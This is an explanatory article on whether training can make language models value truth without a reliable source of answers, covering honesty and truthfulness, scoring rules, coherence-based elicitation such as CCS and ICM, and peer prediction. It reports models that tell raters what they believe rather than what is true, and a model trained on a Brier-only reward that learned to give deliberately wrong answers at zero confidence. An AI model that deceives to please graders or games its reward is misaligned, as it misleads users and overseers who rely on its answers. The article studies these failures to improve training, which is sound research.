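# Training AI systems to value truth without a reliable source of truth

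## What it means to value accuracy, and why training needs a standard of truth

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then adjust it further, usually by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks approve. At each stage, the standard is usually what people wrote or what a grader accepted, rather than the truth itself. This hardly matters when the writers and graders are right, but when they are wrong, training pushes the model towards their errors. Unsettled questions have no known correct answer to train towards. Researchers who hope to use AI systems on such questions, in science, philosophy or AI safety itself, therefore ask whether training can make a model prefer true answers when nobody can reliably say which answers are true.

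### Honesty, truthfulness and truth-seeking

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post that grew out of an AI safety fellowship programme at Anthropic, presents an invented case that separates several things "caring about the truth" might mean. In 1543, just after Copernicus has published his book, someone asks LatGPT, a language model trained largely on church texts, whether he is right that the Earth moves round the Sun. The history is simplified, but the example works with any model that has absorbed an institution's official view.

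LatGPT might reason privately that heliocentrism is probably correct, but answer that it is false because the questioner is a clergyman who will be angry to hear otherwise. Or it might conclude that heliocentrism is false because it contradicts the Pope, and give the same answer. Or it might reason that astronomical observations are a better source than the Pope and that heliocentrism explains past observations better, and answer that heliocentrism might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.

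The first two replies are identical, and both are untruthful, since truthfulness means saying what is true. They differ in honesty, which means saying what one believes to be true. The papal LatGPT believes its false reply and so is honest, but the frightened LatGPT is dishonest. Only the astronomical LatGPT shows truth-seeking, the practice of revising one's beliefs towards the truth through reasoning and evidence. Suppose a grader in 1543 shares the church's view and marks the three replies without seeing the reasoning behind them. She would give full marks to the first two, which she cannot tell apart, and mark down the only reply that followed the evidence. Training on her marks would make LatGPT more dishonest or more deluded, and she could not tell which.

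*Truthful AI* (2021), a long paper on standards for what AI systems assert, puts the vocabulary into logical form. For every statement S:

- a system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true;
- it is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S;
- it is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A system that is honest (it states only what it believes) and free from delusion (it believes only what is true) is also truthful. Neither property is enough alone, although a system with neither can tell the truth by accident if it believes a falsehood and lies about it. Training only for honesty leaves a loophole, because if training also rewards a particular false statement, a model can earn both rewards by coming to believe it. A system that believes nothing and states nothing is honest, free from delusion and truthful, so a useful target has to include answering questions. *Truthful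 AI* recommends a weaker standard than truth, under which systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where the system could feasibly have recognised this. One reason is that nobody has full knowledge of what is true, so any institution that judged AI statements would make mistakes.

Truth-seeking is harder to define than the other two. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes it as a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge the beliefs that training has stored in its parameters. A model should not challenge all of them all the time, so one could add the condition "when the change is towards the truth". That requires choosing a measure of truth (predictive power, correspondence with reality, survival of attempts at refutation), and none of these is easy to build into a training procedure outside fields like mathematics.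 The post therefore lists seven failures of truth-seeking instead, including confirmation bias, parroting common wisdom and hiding conceptual confusion.

A tester can measure confirmation bias without knowing any right answers. If a reasoner updates as probability theory prescribes, its later belief, averaged over what the reasoning might turn up, equals its starting belief. So if a tester can predict from a model's starting belief which way its reasoning will move that belief, the reasoning is biased. However, a model that never changes its mind would pass this test, because the test detects only one kind of error. It also doesn't show which answer is right.

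### Beliefs that track the facts

If the Pope had happened to endorse Copernicus, the papal LatGPT would hold the right belief, but for a reason unconnected with the planets. In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick based a theory of knowledge on the missing connection, which philosophers call truth-tracking. As *Where Tracking Loses Traction* (Barrington 2020) sets out the theory, a person knows a proposition if it is true, she believes it, and two further conditions hold. The first, sensitivity, is that she would not believe the proposition if it were false. The second, adherence, is that she would believe it if it were true, even in slightly different circumstances. Both conditions concern possible situations close to the actual one.

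LatGPT's deference is insensitive to the truth, because if the heavens were arranged differently and the church texts stayed the same, its belief would stay the same too. The astronomical reasoning is more sensitive, provided that a different arrangement would eventually produce different observations.

Nozick amended his conditions for knowledge to handle the case of a grandmother who sees her grandson running about and correctly believes that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him at home and told her that he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. Yet she surely knows that he is well. Nozick's amendment holds the method fixed. If the boy had been ill and she had used the same method, looking at him, she would not have believed that he was well. The amendment suits language models because they have many methods. A model may track the facts when it works through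 a calculation but not when it repeats what most of its sources assert.

Barrington raises two objections that are relevant here. The first is that Nozick gives no principled way to decide what counts as the same method. "Looking at Grandson" and "watching Grandson zip around" both describe what the grandmother did, but if methods are defined as narrowly as the second, the evidence can no longer vary and no belief is sensitive to anything. The second objection is that a belief may track the truth without good reason behind it. A patient who trusts a medical test that all the published evidence discredits, but which happens to be accurate, tracks the facts by luck. This objection may defeat the theory as an account of knowledge, but someone training a model can accept it, since reliable answers are useful even when nobody can justify them. The first objection is more of a problem for training,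 because whether a model counts as tracking the truth will depend on how widely the tester varies the conditions.

A belief can track a fact without direct contact with it. Barrington's example is a person who sees lightning and expects thunder. The thunder has not happened yet, so it cannot have caused the belief, but without the lightning there would have been neither thunder nor belief. Similarly, a model might track facts through writers who observed them, as long as they would have written something different if the facts had been different.

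### What prediction and feedback reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which they break into tokens (words or fragments of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the token that actually followed. The loss, which training minimizes, is the negative logarithm of that probability, and its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the text. A model with only this training is called a base model, and its training rewarded likely text. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical model that answers "seven years of bad luck" when a user asks what happens if you break a mirror, then calls this a superstition when the user asks whether it is true. Each reply is a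 likely continuation of the text before it, so neither is a mistake by the standard of the model's training.

Removing errors from the training text would not close the gap. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) considered arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody could work out from the rest of the training data. Forecasts are ordinarily called calibrated when events happen as often as predicted, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Kalai and Vempala used a version of this condition for text generation. They proved that a base model which meets it, and for which no single fact is too probable, must generate falsehoods at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the facts occur once, roughly a fifth of the model's statements of this kind will be false, even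 when every sentence in the data is true. Their analysis gives no statistical reason for such errors on facts that recur, or on systematic matters like arithmetic.

In the later stage, raters mark answers as good or bad, and reinforcement learning, which is training by numerical reward, makes answers like the good ones more frequent. The Astral Codex Ten essay considers what rule a model could learn from these marks. If the raters mark one false answer as right and the model can tell that it is false, "say what is true" no longer fits all the marks, but "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does. A system that follows the second rule is an evaluation simulator. If the raters make no mistakes, both rules fit equally well, so the marks don't favor either one. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article on AI tools that help people work out what is true, adds a concern about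 conceptual research. People are poor judges, in the moment, of whether a clarification makes something clearer or is merely satisfying, so rewarding what they find helpful could easily train models to be persuasive.

A test can reward guessing even when its markers know every answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens when tests count only correct answers. A wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn zero, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Kalai and colleagues' alternative, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen threshold. With t at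 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 0.75. The model therefore does best by answering when it is more than 75% sure and otherwise admitting that it does not know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the related point that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, but that a model can decline to answer them.

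### What a scoring rule draws out

Instead of fixing a threshold, a trainer can ask the model for a probability and score it. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probability forecasts under which reporting one's real probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is the standard example. For a report q and an outcome y, which is 1 if the thing is true and 0 if not, the cost is (q − y)². If the true probability is p, the expected cost is

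p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The reporter controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. Suppose p = 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 also gets 0.25, so this much overconfidence removes the entire advantage of knowing which outcome is more likely.

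Suppose that no one can observe the outcomes, so the trainer uses labels from a crowd instead. The crowd says yes 90% of the time where the true probability is 0.7. The algebra is the same with 0.9 in place of p, so the best report is 0.9. Its expected penalty is 0.09, compared with 0.13 for reporting 0.7. The scoring rule is working correctly, because it elicits the probability of whatever it scores against, which here is the crowd's label. In the same way, LatGPT would learn to predict the clergy's answers accurately if it were scored against them.

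Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, worked out what a repair requires. Say the crowd accepts every true statement and also two thirds of the false ones, which produces the 90% (0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3). Their correction keeps the cost of a yes label at (1 − q)² and changes the cost of a no label from q² to 3q² − 2(1 − q)². The expected cost becomes

0.9(1 − q)² + 0.1[3q² − 2(1 − q)²] = 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q²,

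which is the score against the truth, and 0.7 is once more the best report. The trainer never saw a true answer. But she had to know how often the crowd rejects truths and how often it accepts falsehoods. When those two error rates add up to one, the labels carry no information and no correction exists; when they come close to one, the corrected score is very noisy.

Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the error rates from how often different reporters agree. This assumes that, for a given true answer, the reporters' errors are independent. Church texts that copy one another would violate this assumption. Even with independent reporters, the method needs outside information about whether the true answer is yes for more or fewer than half of the questions. Without it, the method can't distinguish honest reporters from reporters who all reverse their answers in a world where the facts are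 also reversed.

Calibration does not guarantee accuracy. A forecaster who says 70% every day in a town where it rains on 70% of days is calibrated but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. Tan and colleagues show that a model that chooses its own answer and then states its confidence in it can be well calibrated and almost always wrong. They trained Qwen 2.5, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, on several sets of questions. On the easier problems of one mathematics set, the model was right 95% of the time when it was rewarded only for correctness. When the Brier score was the only reward, it was right 0.03% of the time. A wrong answer given with zero confidence earns a perfect Brier score, and the model learned to answer that way.

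The remedy is to reward correctness as well. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give one point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier penalty. A model that reports its real confidence p then expects a reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². Because this rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its real confidence in it. But when Tan and colleagues doubled the weight on the Brier penalty, the expected reward became 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. On such questions, a deliberate wrong answer at zero confidence earns more on average than an honest attempt. On a reading task with some of the source passages removed, accuracy fell from 21% to under 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. All these schemes, sound or not, include a term for whether the answer is correct,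 and somebody or something has to supply it.

### Three readings of "values accuracy"

The claim that training has made a model value accuracy may mean only that the model gave accurate answers in training. It may instead mean that the model has a disposition to keep answering accurately when conditions change, for example when the questioner is prone to anger or when the subject is one that no grader has ever marked. The most ambitious version is that something inside the model works as an aim at accuracy and causes its answers to be accurate.

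A model's record of accuracy is easy to establish where correct answers are available, but it shows little else. As the Astral Codex Ten essay argues about marks, a model that gives true answers and one that gives the answers its markers believe will both get perfect scores if the markers are always right. To support the claim about disposition, a tester has to use questions on which the true answer and the approved answer differ, and see which one the model gives. This is an experimental version of Nozick's sensitivity condition, and it has the same problem of how widely to vary the conditions.

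For the claim about causes, the closest thing to a criterion is the test *Truthful AI* proposes for when to say that an AI system has beliefs. The beliefs we ascribe to the system should predict its behaviour in situations where it acts competently, and they should correspond in a natural way to the computations that produce that behaviour. We can apply the same test to aims. The second condition requires looking inside the model, which makes the claim about causes the hardest reading to check.

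A disposition to accuracy does not obviously need an inner aim. A thermometer tracks the temperature over a wide range of conditions without aiming at anything. An inner aim also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A LatGPT that wanted only the truth about the planets, but had only church texts as evidence, might well get them wrong. For someone who wants to rely on a model's answers to questions nobody can check, the disposition matters most, and an inner aim would matter mainly as a reason to expect that disposition to last.

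### Truth oracles and training without rewards

A truth oracle is a source that gives the correct answer to every question asked of it during training. No such source exists for most questions. For some of them, a verifier can partly substitute for one. A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a proof checker, a test suite for software or a record of what happened. Forethought says AI coding agents are strong partly because it is easy to find out whether code works. It also considers forecasting a favourable case, because events eventually settle the question. It considers conceptual work the least favourable case, where people disagree even about what makes an answer good.

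In a discussion of truth, "reward-free" should mean that no reward comes from a judge who knows the answer. Methods that fit this description, often called "oracle-free", may still use a reward computed from other signals. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes one method with a reward and one without. In the first, researchers list the considerations in a human-written answer and use reinforcement learning to reward the model for the share of them it mentions. They don't rely on the human's conclusion, and no one in the process knows the truth. In the second, the model answers a batch of questions, then answers each one again over several rounds with its other answers in view, and receives no reward. Both methods still have a standard, which is the human's considerations in the first and agreement with the model's own answers in the second. Neither standard needs an oracle,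 but whether either one leads to the truth is a separate question.

There are five competing views on what could replace a reliable source of truth in training. The first is that a model has already learned a lot about what is true from its training text, and that searching for the answers that fit together best will recover this knowledge. The second would have several models score one another under rules that give true reports the highest scores. The third would relabel each training text as a record that someone said something, so that the model must infer what is true to explain why people said what they did. The fourth is that models become accurate by training on questions whose answers a procedure can check, so the practical task is to make more questions checkable. The fifth is that no arrangement of text is enough, because a system can value truth only if events in the world can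 show that it is wrong.

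## The view that the model already knows and consistency can bring it out

Base models aren't trained to tell the truth, but they may still need some notion of truth to predict text well. A web page that contains three false medical claims will probably contain a fourth, and a worked solution that has been correct so far will probably end with the right total. Telling these two kinds of text apart helps a model predict both. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, argue that ordinary training can lead a model to represent truth internally, because truth is a useful feature for many tasks.

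If this view is right, a trainer only has to select a concept of correctness that the model already has and get the model to apply it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) calls this unsupervised elicitation when the trainer supplies no labelled examples. The approach is attractive because the trainer's own ignorance matters less when she provides no answers, since she cannot pass on wrong ones.

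She still needs a way to recognise the right concept, and the proposal is to look for coherence. True statements never contradict one another, but a false statement can contradict both true statements and other false ones. False beliefs can also be consistent with each other, as in a well-plotted novel, but each new one has more beliefs to fit with. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* states the intuition that more consistent systems of belief are more likely to be correct. This is a claim about likelihood, so it needs experimental evidence.

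### Finding truth in a model's activations

This line of work began with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in the same paper. CCS uses the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes a text. It ignores the model's answers and leaves the model unchanged. For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write a contrast pair: the question answered "Yes" and the question answered "No". Exactly one of the two is true. They record the activations for both texts and subtract from each the average for all texts with the same ending, because otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the last word. Then they fit a probe, a small formula that turns a weighted sum of the activations into a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that the text is true.

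The probe has no labels to learn from, so the researchers fit it by minimising a loss that depends only on its own outputs. If p⁺ is its probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its probability for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by giving every text a probability of 0.5. The second term, the confidence loss, prevents this by penalising the smaller probability for being above zero. A probe that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a total loss of 0.25, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. The confidence loss would not be enough on its own either, because a probe could give zero to both texts and so treat both answers as false.

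The loss does not fix which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gives 0.1 to the statement that cats are mammals and 0.9 to its denial also has a loss of 0.01. Liu and Chen's correction for noisy labels has the same ambiguity. Burns and colleagues scored both readings of each probe against the test labels and kept the better one. They also describe how conjunctions could in principle identify the true end without labels. The probe sorts claims into two groups, one true and one false. Joining a claim from each group with "and" produces a false statement, so whichever group the probe puts that statement in should be the false one.

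The tests of CCS covered six models and ten datasets, which ranged from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had trained on nine of the ten datasets), CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards one option. A probe fitted with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

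Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to try to induce more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The view predicts this pattern when a model's answers don't match its internal representation of the truth. However, correctly answered questions at the start had much the same effect on the answers, so accuracy may have fallen simply because the prefix was unlike anything in the model's training.

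A probe fitted only to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other tasks, slightly more than probes fitted to each task separately. Simply taking the direction along which the paired activations differed most gave 70.1%. Burns and colleagues infer that truth is a salient feature, meaning one the model represents strongly. But critics later proved that other features can satisfy the same loss, so accuracy on these datasets does not establish what the probe found. CCS also depends on the model evaluating a statement's truth as it processes the statement, and Burns and colleagues do not know exactly when models do this.

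### Searching for labels that fit together

CCS reads a model without changing it, whereas Wen and colleagues wanted labels that could be used to train one. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a set of claims and searches for the assignment of True and False labels that is most coherent according to the base model.

The main part of the score is mutual predictability. ICM removes one label, puts all the other labelled claims into the model's prompt as examples, and records the probability that the model gives to the missing label. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

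P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims),

where D is the labelled set, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The sum is high when the labels appear to follow one rule that the model recognises. The other part, I(D), counts contradictions under a simple rule, for example that two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right. The full score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where α sets the weight of predictability. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

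An example with four claims shows how the parts interact:

1. Everest is taller than Mont Blanc.
2. Mont Blanc is taller than Everest.
3. The Nile is longer than the Danube.
4. The Danube is longer than the Nile.

The logical rule is that a claim and its reverse get opposite labels. Labelling by correctness gives True, False, True, False. Labelling a claim True when the first of its two names comes earlier in the alphabet gives True, False, False, True. Both labellings satisfy the rule, so I is zero for both and only mutual predictability can distinguish them.

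Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each correctness label when given the other three, because labels that mark true claims are a familiar pattern. It assigns only 0.4 to each alphabetical label when given the other three. Using natural logarithms, P is 4 × ln 0.8 = −0.89 for correctness and 4 × ln 0.4 = −3.67 for the alphabet. With α at 50, the scores are about −45 for correctness and −183 for the alphabet, so the correctness labels score much higher.

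Now label all four claims True. Three Trues in a row make a fourth easy to predict, so suppose that the model assigns it 0.9. Then P is −0.42 and αP is −21. This labelling contains two contradictions, and the formula counts each of them in both directions, so the penalty is 4. The score is −25, which beats the correct labelling. Wen and colleagues met this problem in practice. Maximising U still left many contradictions, so they made the search repair contradictions directly. It runs as follows:

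1. Choose about eight claims and label them at random. With no labels at all, the model performed close to chance, and starting with random labels on every claim often trapped the search in a poor solution.
2. Choose another claim, which may already have a label. Favour unlabelled claims that have a logical connection to labelled ones.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable in light of all the others.
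4. If this creates a contradiction, try every permitted combination of labels for the clashing pair and adopt the one with the highest U.
5. Keep the change if U has gone up. If U has gone down by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search.

The last step comes from simulated annealing, a standard method for searching when there are too many combinations to check. With the settings Wen and colleagues report, T is 10 at the first step and about 1.3 at the thousandth. The search therefore accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 with a probability of 61% at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth. Accepting such changes early helps the search leave a bad set of labels that no single improvement would fix. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

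### How well the recovered labels worked

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three benchmarks, using base models from Meta's Llama 3 family. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the task was to judge whether proposed solutions were correct. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, and the task was to accept or reject candidate answers. Alpaca contains pairs of chatbot responses, and the task was to pick the more helpful and harmless one. The researchers then trained the model on the labels from the search and tested it on new items.

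| Benchmark | Base model without examples | CCS probe | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | about 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | about 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (one crowd worker per item) |

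The researchers thought these results were "too good to be true", so they repeated the search on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code. The Alpaca result measures agreement with people, because the standard was the majority vote of four human raters. TruthfulQA tests truth more directly, since a model that merely repeated what most people say should do badly on questions chosen because people often get them wrong.

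Another check compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels in which the errors were random. The model did substantially better with ICM's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that those labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task, as the view would predict. This also means that the remaining errors probably follow a pattern, which a model trained on them may learn.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task where a model outperforms people, telling which of two blog posts was by a man and which by a woman. Five human annotators averaged about 60%. ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on the correct labels. The annotators' answers were often wrong even though they perfectly followed the consistency rule that the search used (if A is more likely than B to be by a man, B is not more likely than A), so that rule cannot explain ICM's accuracy. The result shows that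 a model can be better at a task than the people who would have graded it. It does not show that a model can go beyond its sources, because a base model has presumably read a great deal of writing by people whose gender is evident.

In the largest experiment, Wen and colleagues trained an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They used a version of ICM for long texts, which splits the data into parts and relabels each part with a model fine-tuned on the rest, instead of putting examples in the prompt. They labelled 5,000 comparisons between responses this way and used them to train a reward model, which scores responses in place of human raters. They then trained one assistant against this reward model and another against a reward model built from Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels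 did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better. The scores came from a third reward model, so they measure approval rather than truth.

An earlier version of the experiment had a more favourable result. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about that version, Wen, Ankner and colleagues report that a preference model rated an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku above its human-supervised counterpart. They add that people still have to describe the task or write the principles an assistant should follow, because the algorithm gives only limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

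Wen and colleagues also designed a task that they expected to defeat the method. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, generated pairs in which only one poem mentioned it, and counted that poem as better. ICM, given only the instruction to judge which poem was better, did no better than guessing. The preference was coherent but unrelated to the model's idea of a good poem. ICM can select only a concept that is already salient to the model for the task. It could therefore answer an open scientific question only if the model's notion of correctness already extends to that question.

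### Simpler methods and hidden help

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that bootstrapped few-shot labelling achieves most of what ICM does with less compute. The model first labels some claims without any examples. The researchers put eight of these labelled claims, four True and four False, into the prompt as examples, and the model labels a new batch. They then use claims from that batch as examples in a longer prompt, and so on. The method doesn't compute mutual predictability, but it may raise it indirectly, because earlier labels influence each new one.

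Shrivastava and colleagues took the performance gap between a model given no examples and one given many correctly labelled examples, and measured how much of it each method closed. Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap, depending on the dataset, so much of the benefit apparently comes from showing the model what kind of task it faces. Bootstrapping combined with a consistency rule closed 83–100%.

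Bootstrapping takes much less computation than ICM. Every time ICM considers a label, it has to run the model on all the claims labelled so far, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of claims. Labelling 256 claims with a 70-billion-parameter model took ICM hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

These experiments also raise doubts about why ICM works. A commenter on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the forum post that announced ICM, was mentoring follow-up work and said they were more sceptical that mutual predictability matters much. Another reader, who had tried to replicate the method, thought that consistency and the word naming the quality to be judged, such as "truthfulness", mattered more. If so, the trainer still tells the model what to look for, though not which answers have it.

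Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. They declined to report the peak as the method's performance because a user would need correct labels to know to stop there.

A more serious problem with the TruthfulQA result is that its consistency rule used the correct labels, as Shrivastava and colleagues report. The rule forced two answers to the same question to share a label if their correct labels matched, and to have opposite labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its national government, and the benchmark marks London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all as wrong. If the model recognises that London is wrong, the rule makes it label the other three wrong too. This undermines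 the 90.9% as evidence that coherence can overcome popular misconceptions.

Burns and colleagues also used correct labels to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "true", and in every case researchers needed such labels to find out that the accuracy was high. The training is still unsupervised, since the labels need not influence what the model learns. But anyone who applies these methods to questions without known answers has to assume that they will be accurate there too. Shrivastava and colleagues describe their conditions as idealised, with roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, an objective answer to every item and no prominent feature that competes with truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and found that no method they tested was reliable.

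The amount of data also matters. With about 2,000 training items, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, the unsupervised methods nearly matched training on correct labels. With about 30,000, training on correct labels gained roughly ten percentage points, while the unsupervised methods gained less, stayed level or collapsed to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues think that large training runs teach the model something new instead of only bringing out what it already had. Wen and colleagues also accept that the model's existing abilities limit what ICM can do. The near-match on the small datasets may therefore be partly because the model had little to learn from them.

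ICM needs a short list of possible labels, but the repeated re-answering described earlier, a form of bootstrapping, works on free text. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* extends mutual predictability to such answers and finds that the mutual predictability of a model's answers correlates strongly with its standing on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The correlation was strongest when a base model did the predicting, and it grew with the size of that base model. When the predictor was a model trained to follow instructions, the correlation shrank with size. The post suggests that instruction training targets people's preferences while the original text prediction targets truth. But LMArena also records people's preferences, so the correlation is little evidence that the more predictable answers were true. Bootstrapping made the model less likely to sacrifice accuracy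 to avoid giving offence, but did not improve it in general.

### Where the supervision comes from

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that when no one supplies an answer, the accuracy comes from the base model's original training on text. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. They show that ICM and bootstrapping are closely related to maximising coherence.

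Their measure uses the joint probability of all the labels, whereas mutual predictability uses only the probability of each label given the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives probability 0.80 to two claims both being true, 0.18 to both being false and 0.01 to each mixed case. By joint probability, "both true" scores more than four times as high as "both false". But if one claim is true, the other is true with probability 0.80/0.81, or 0.99, and if one is false, the other is false with probability 0.18/0.19, or 0.95, so mutual predictability rates the two labellings almost equally. ICM can therefore give a high score to a set of claims that is improbable as a whole under the model, as long as the claims support one another. Qiu and colleagues connect this with an old worry in philosophy that beliefs which justify each other are circular.

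Qiu and colleagues' main theorem concerns a learner who has N questions with correct answers and many more without. She wants the way of answering the whole collection that will be most accurate on new questions. Countless ways fit the N answers perfectly but differ on everything else, so a perfect fit is not enough. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for complexity, which shrinks as N grows and as the prior probability of the whole set of answers rises. They prove that the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers, and they argue that a model trained on a vast amount of text is the best prior anyone can obtain.

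The theorem supports this view less than it may seem to. N appears in the denominator of the penalty, so the theorem guarantees nothing when there are no correct answers. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture for the fully unsupervised case. A model trained on text also approximates the process that generates what people write. If most writers are wrong about something, that process differs from the one that generates correct answers, and the best available prior may still be a poor one. The theory does explain how coherence could spread knowledge from questions where the text is reliable to related questions where it is less reliable.

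### Coherence while reasoning

A model can also be incoherent over time, if its starting belief predicts which way its reasoning will shift that belief. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turned this predictability into the label-free test for confirmation bias described earlier.

An example shows why a Bayesian reasoner, one who updates as probability theory requires, would pass it. Suppose she gives a paper a 0.4 chance of being accepted, and thinks a favourable first review has probability 0.75 if the paper will be accepted and 0.5 if it won't. A favourable review then has probability 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 overall, and would raise her belief to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. An unfavourable one has probability 0.4 and would lower her belief to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Her expected belief after the review is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, the same as before it. Mathematicians call a quantity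 a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value.

He and colleagues recorded a model's belief before and after reasoning on many questions and fitted a straight line:

change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error.

The estimated slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a Bayesian. If questions that start at 0.3 end at 0.25 on average, and questions that start at 0.7 end at 0.75, the slope is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. In this example, reasoning has moved the model's beliefs further in the direction they already leaned. He and colleagues measured the beliefs by having another model read the reasoning and estimate the confidence expressed in it. Its estimates correlated well with those of two human readers on a small sample (0.88 and 0.72).

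The study tested six models with three instructions on three kinds of question: forecasts of events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and judgments of whether a conference would accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, no score differed significantly from zero.

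A positive score does not always mean bad reasoning. The Bayesian average is taken over what the reasoner expects to find, while the line is fitted to what happened on actual questions, and the two agree only if the starting beliefs were well calibrated. A model whose first guesses were too close to 50%, say 60% for events that happen 90% of the time, would predictably move away from 50% if it reasoned well. He and colleagues therefore still needed correct answers to check whether high scores went with bad reasoning. On forecasting questions with known outcomes, setups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. They could not establish the same link for conference papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. The contested opinions, where the bias was largest, had no correct answers to compare with.

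## The view that truth can be made the winning answer among several models

Coherence checks compare one model's answers with each other. A trainer who has several models can also compare answers across models, and reward each model under rules designed to favor honesty. Economists and computer scientists first designed such rules to pay people for honest reports on matters that nobody could check, such as the quality of a new restaurant. They call this peer prediction, because each person's payment depends on what their peers report.

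### Paying for honesty without knowing the answer

The simplest rule pays two informants when they agree. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) points out that this rule does not encourage honesty in someone who thinks others are unlikely to share her opinion. If a trainer rewarded the astronomical LatGPT for agreeing with other models trained on church texts, it would learn to repeat the Church's view.

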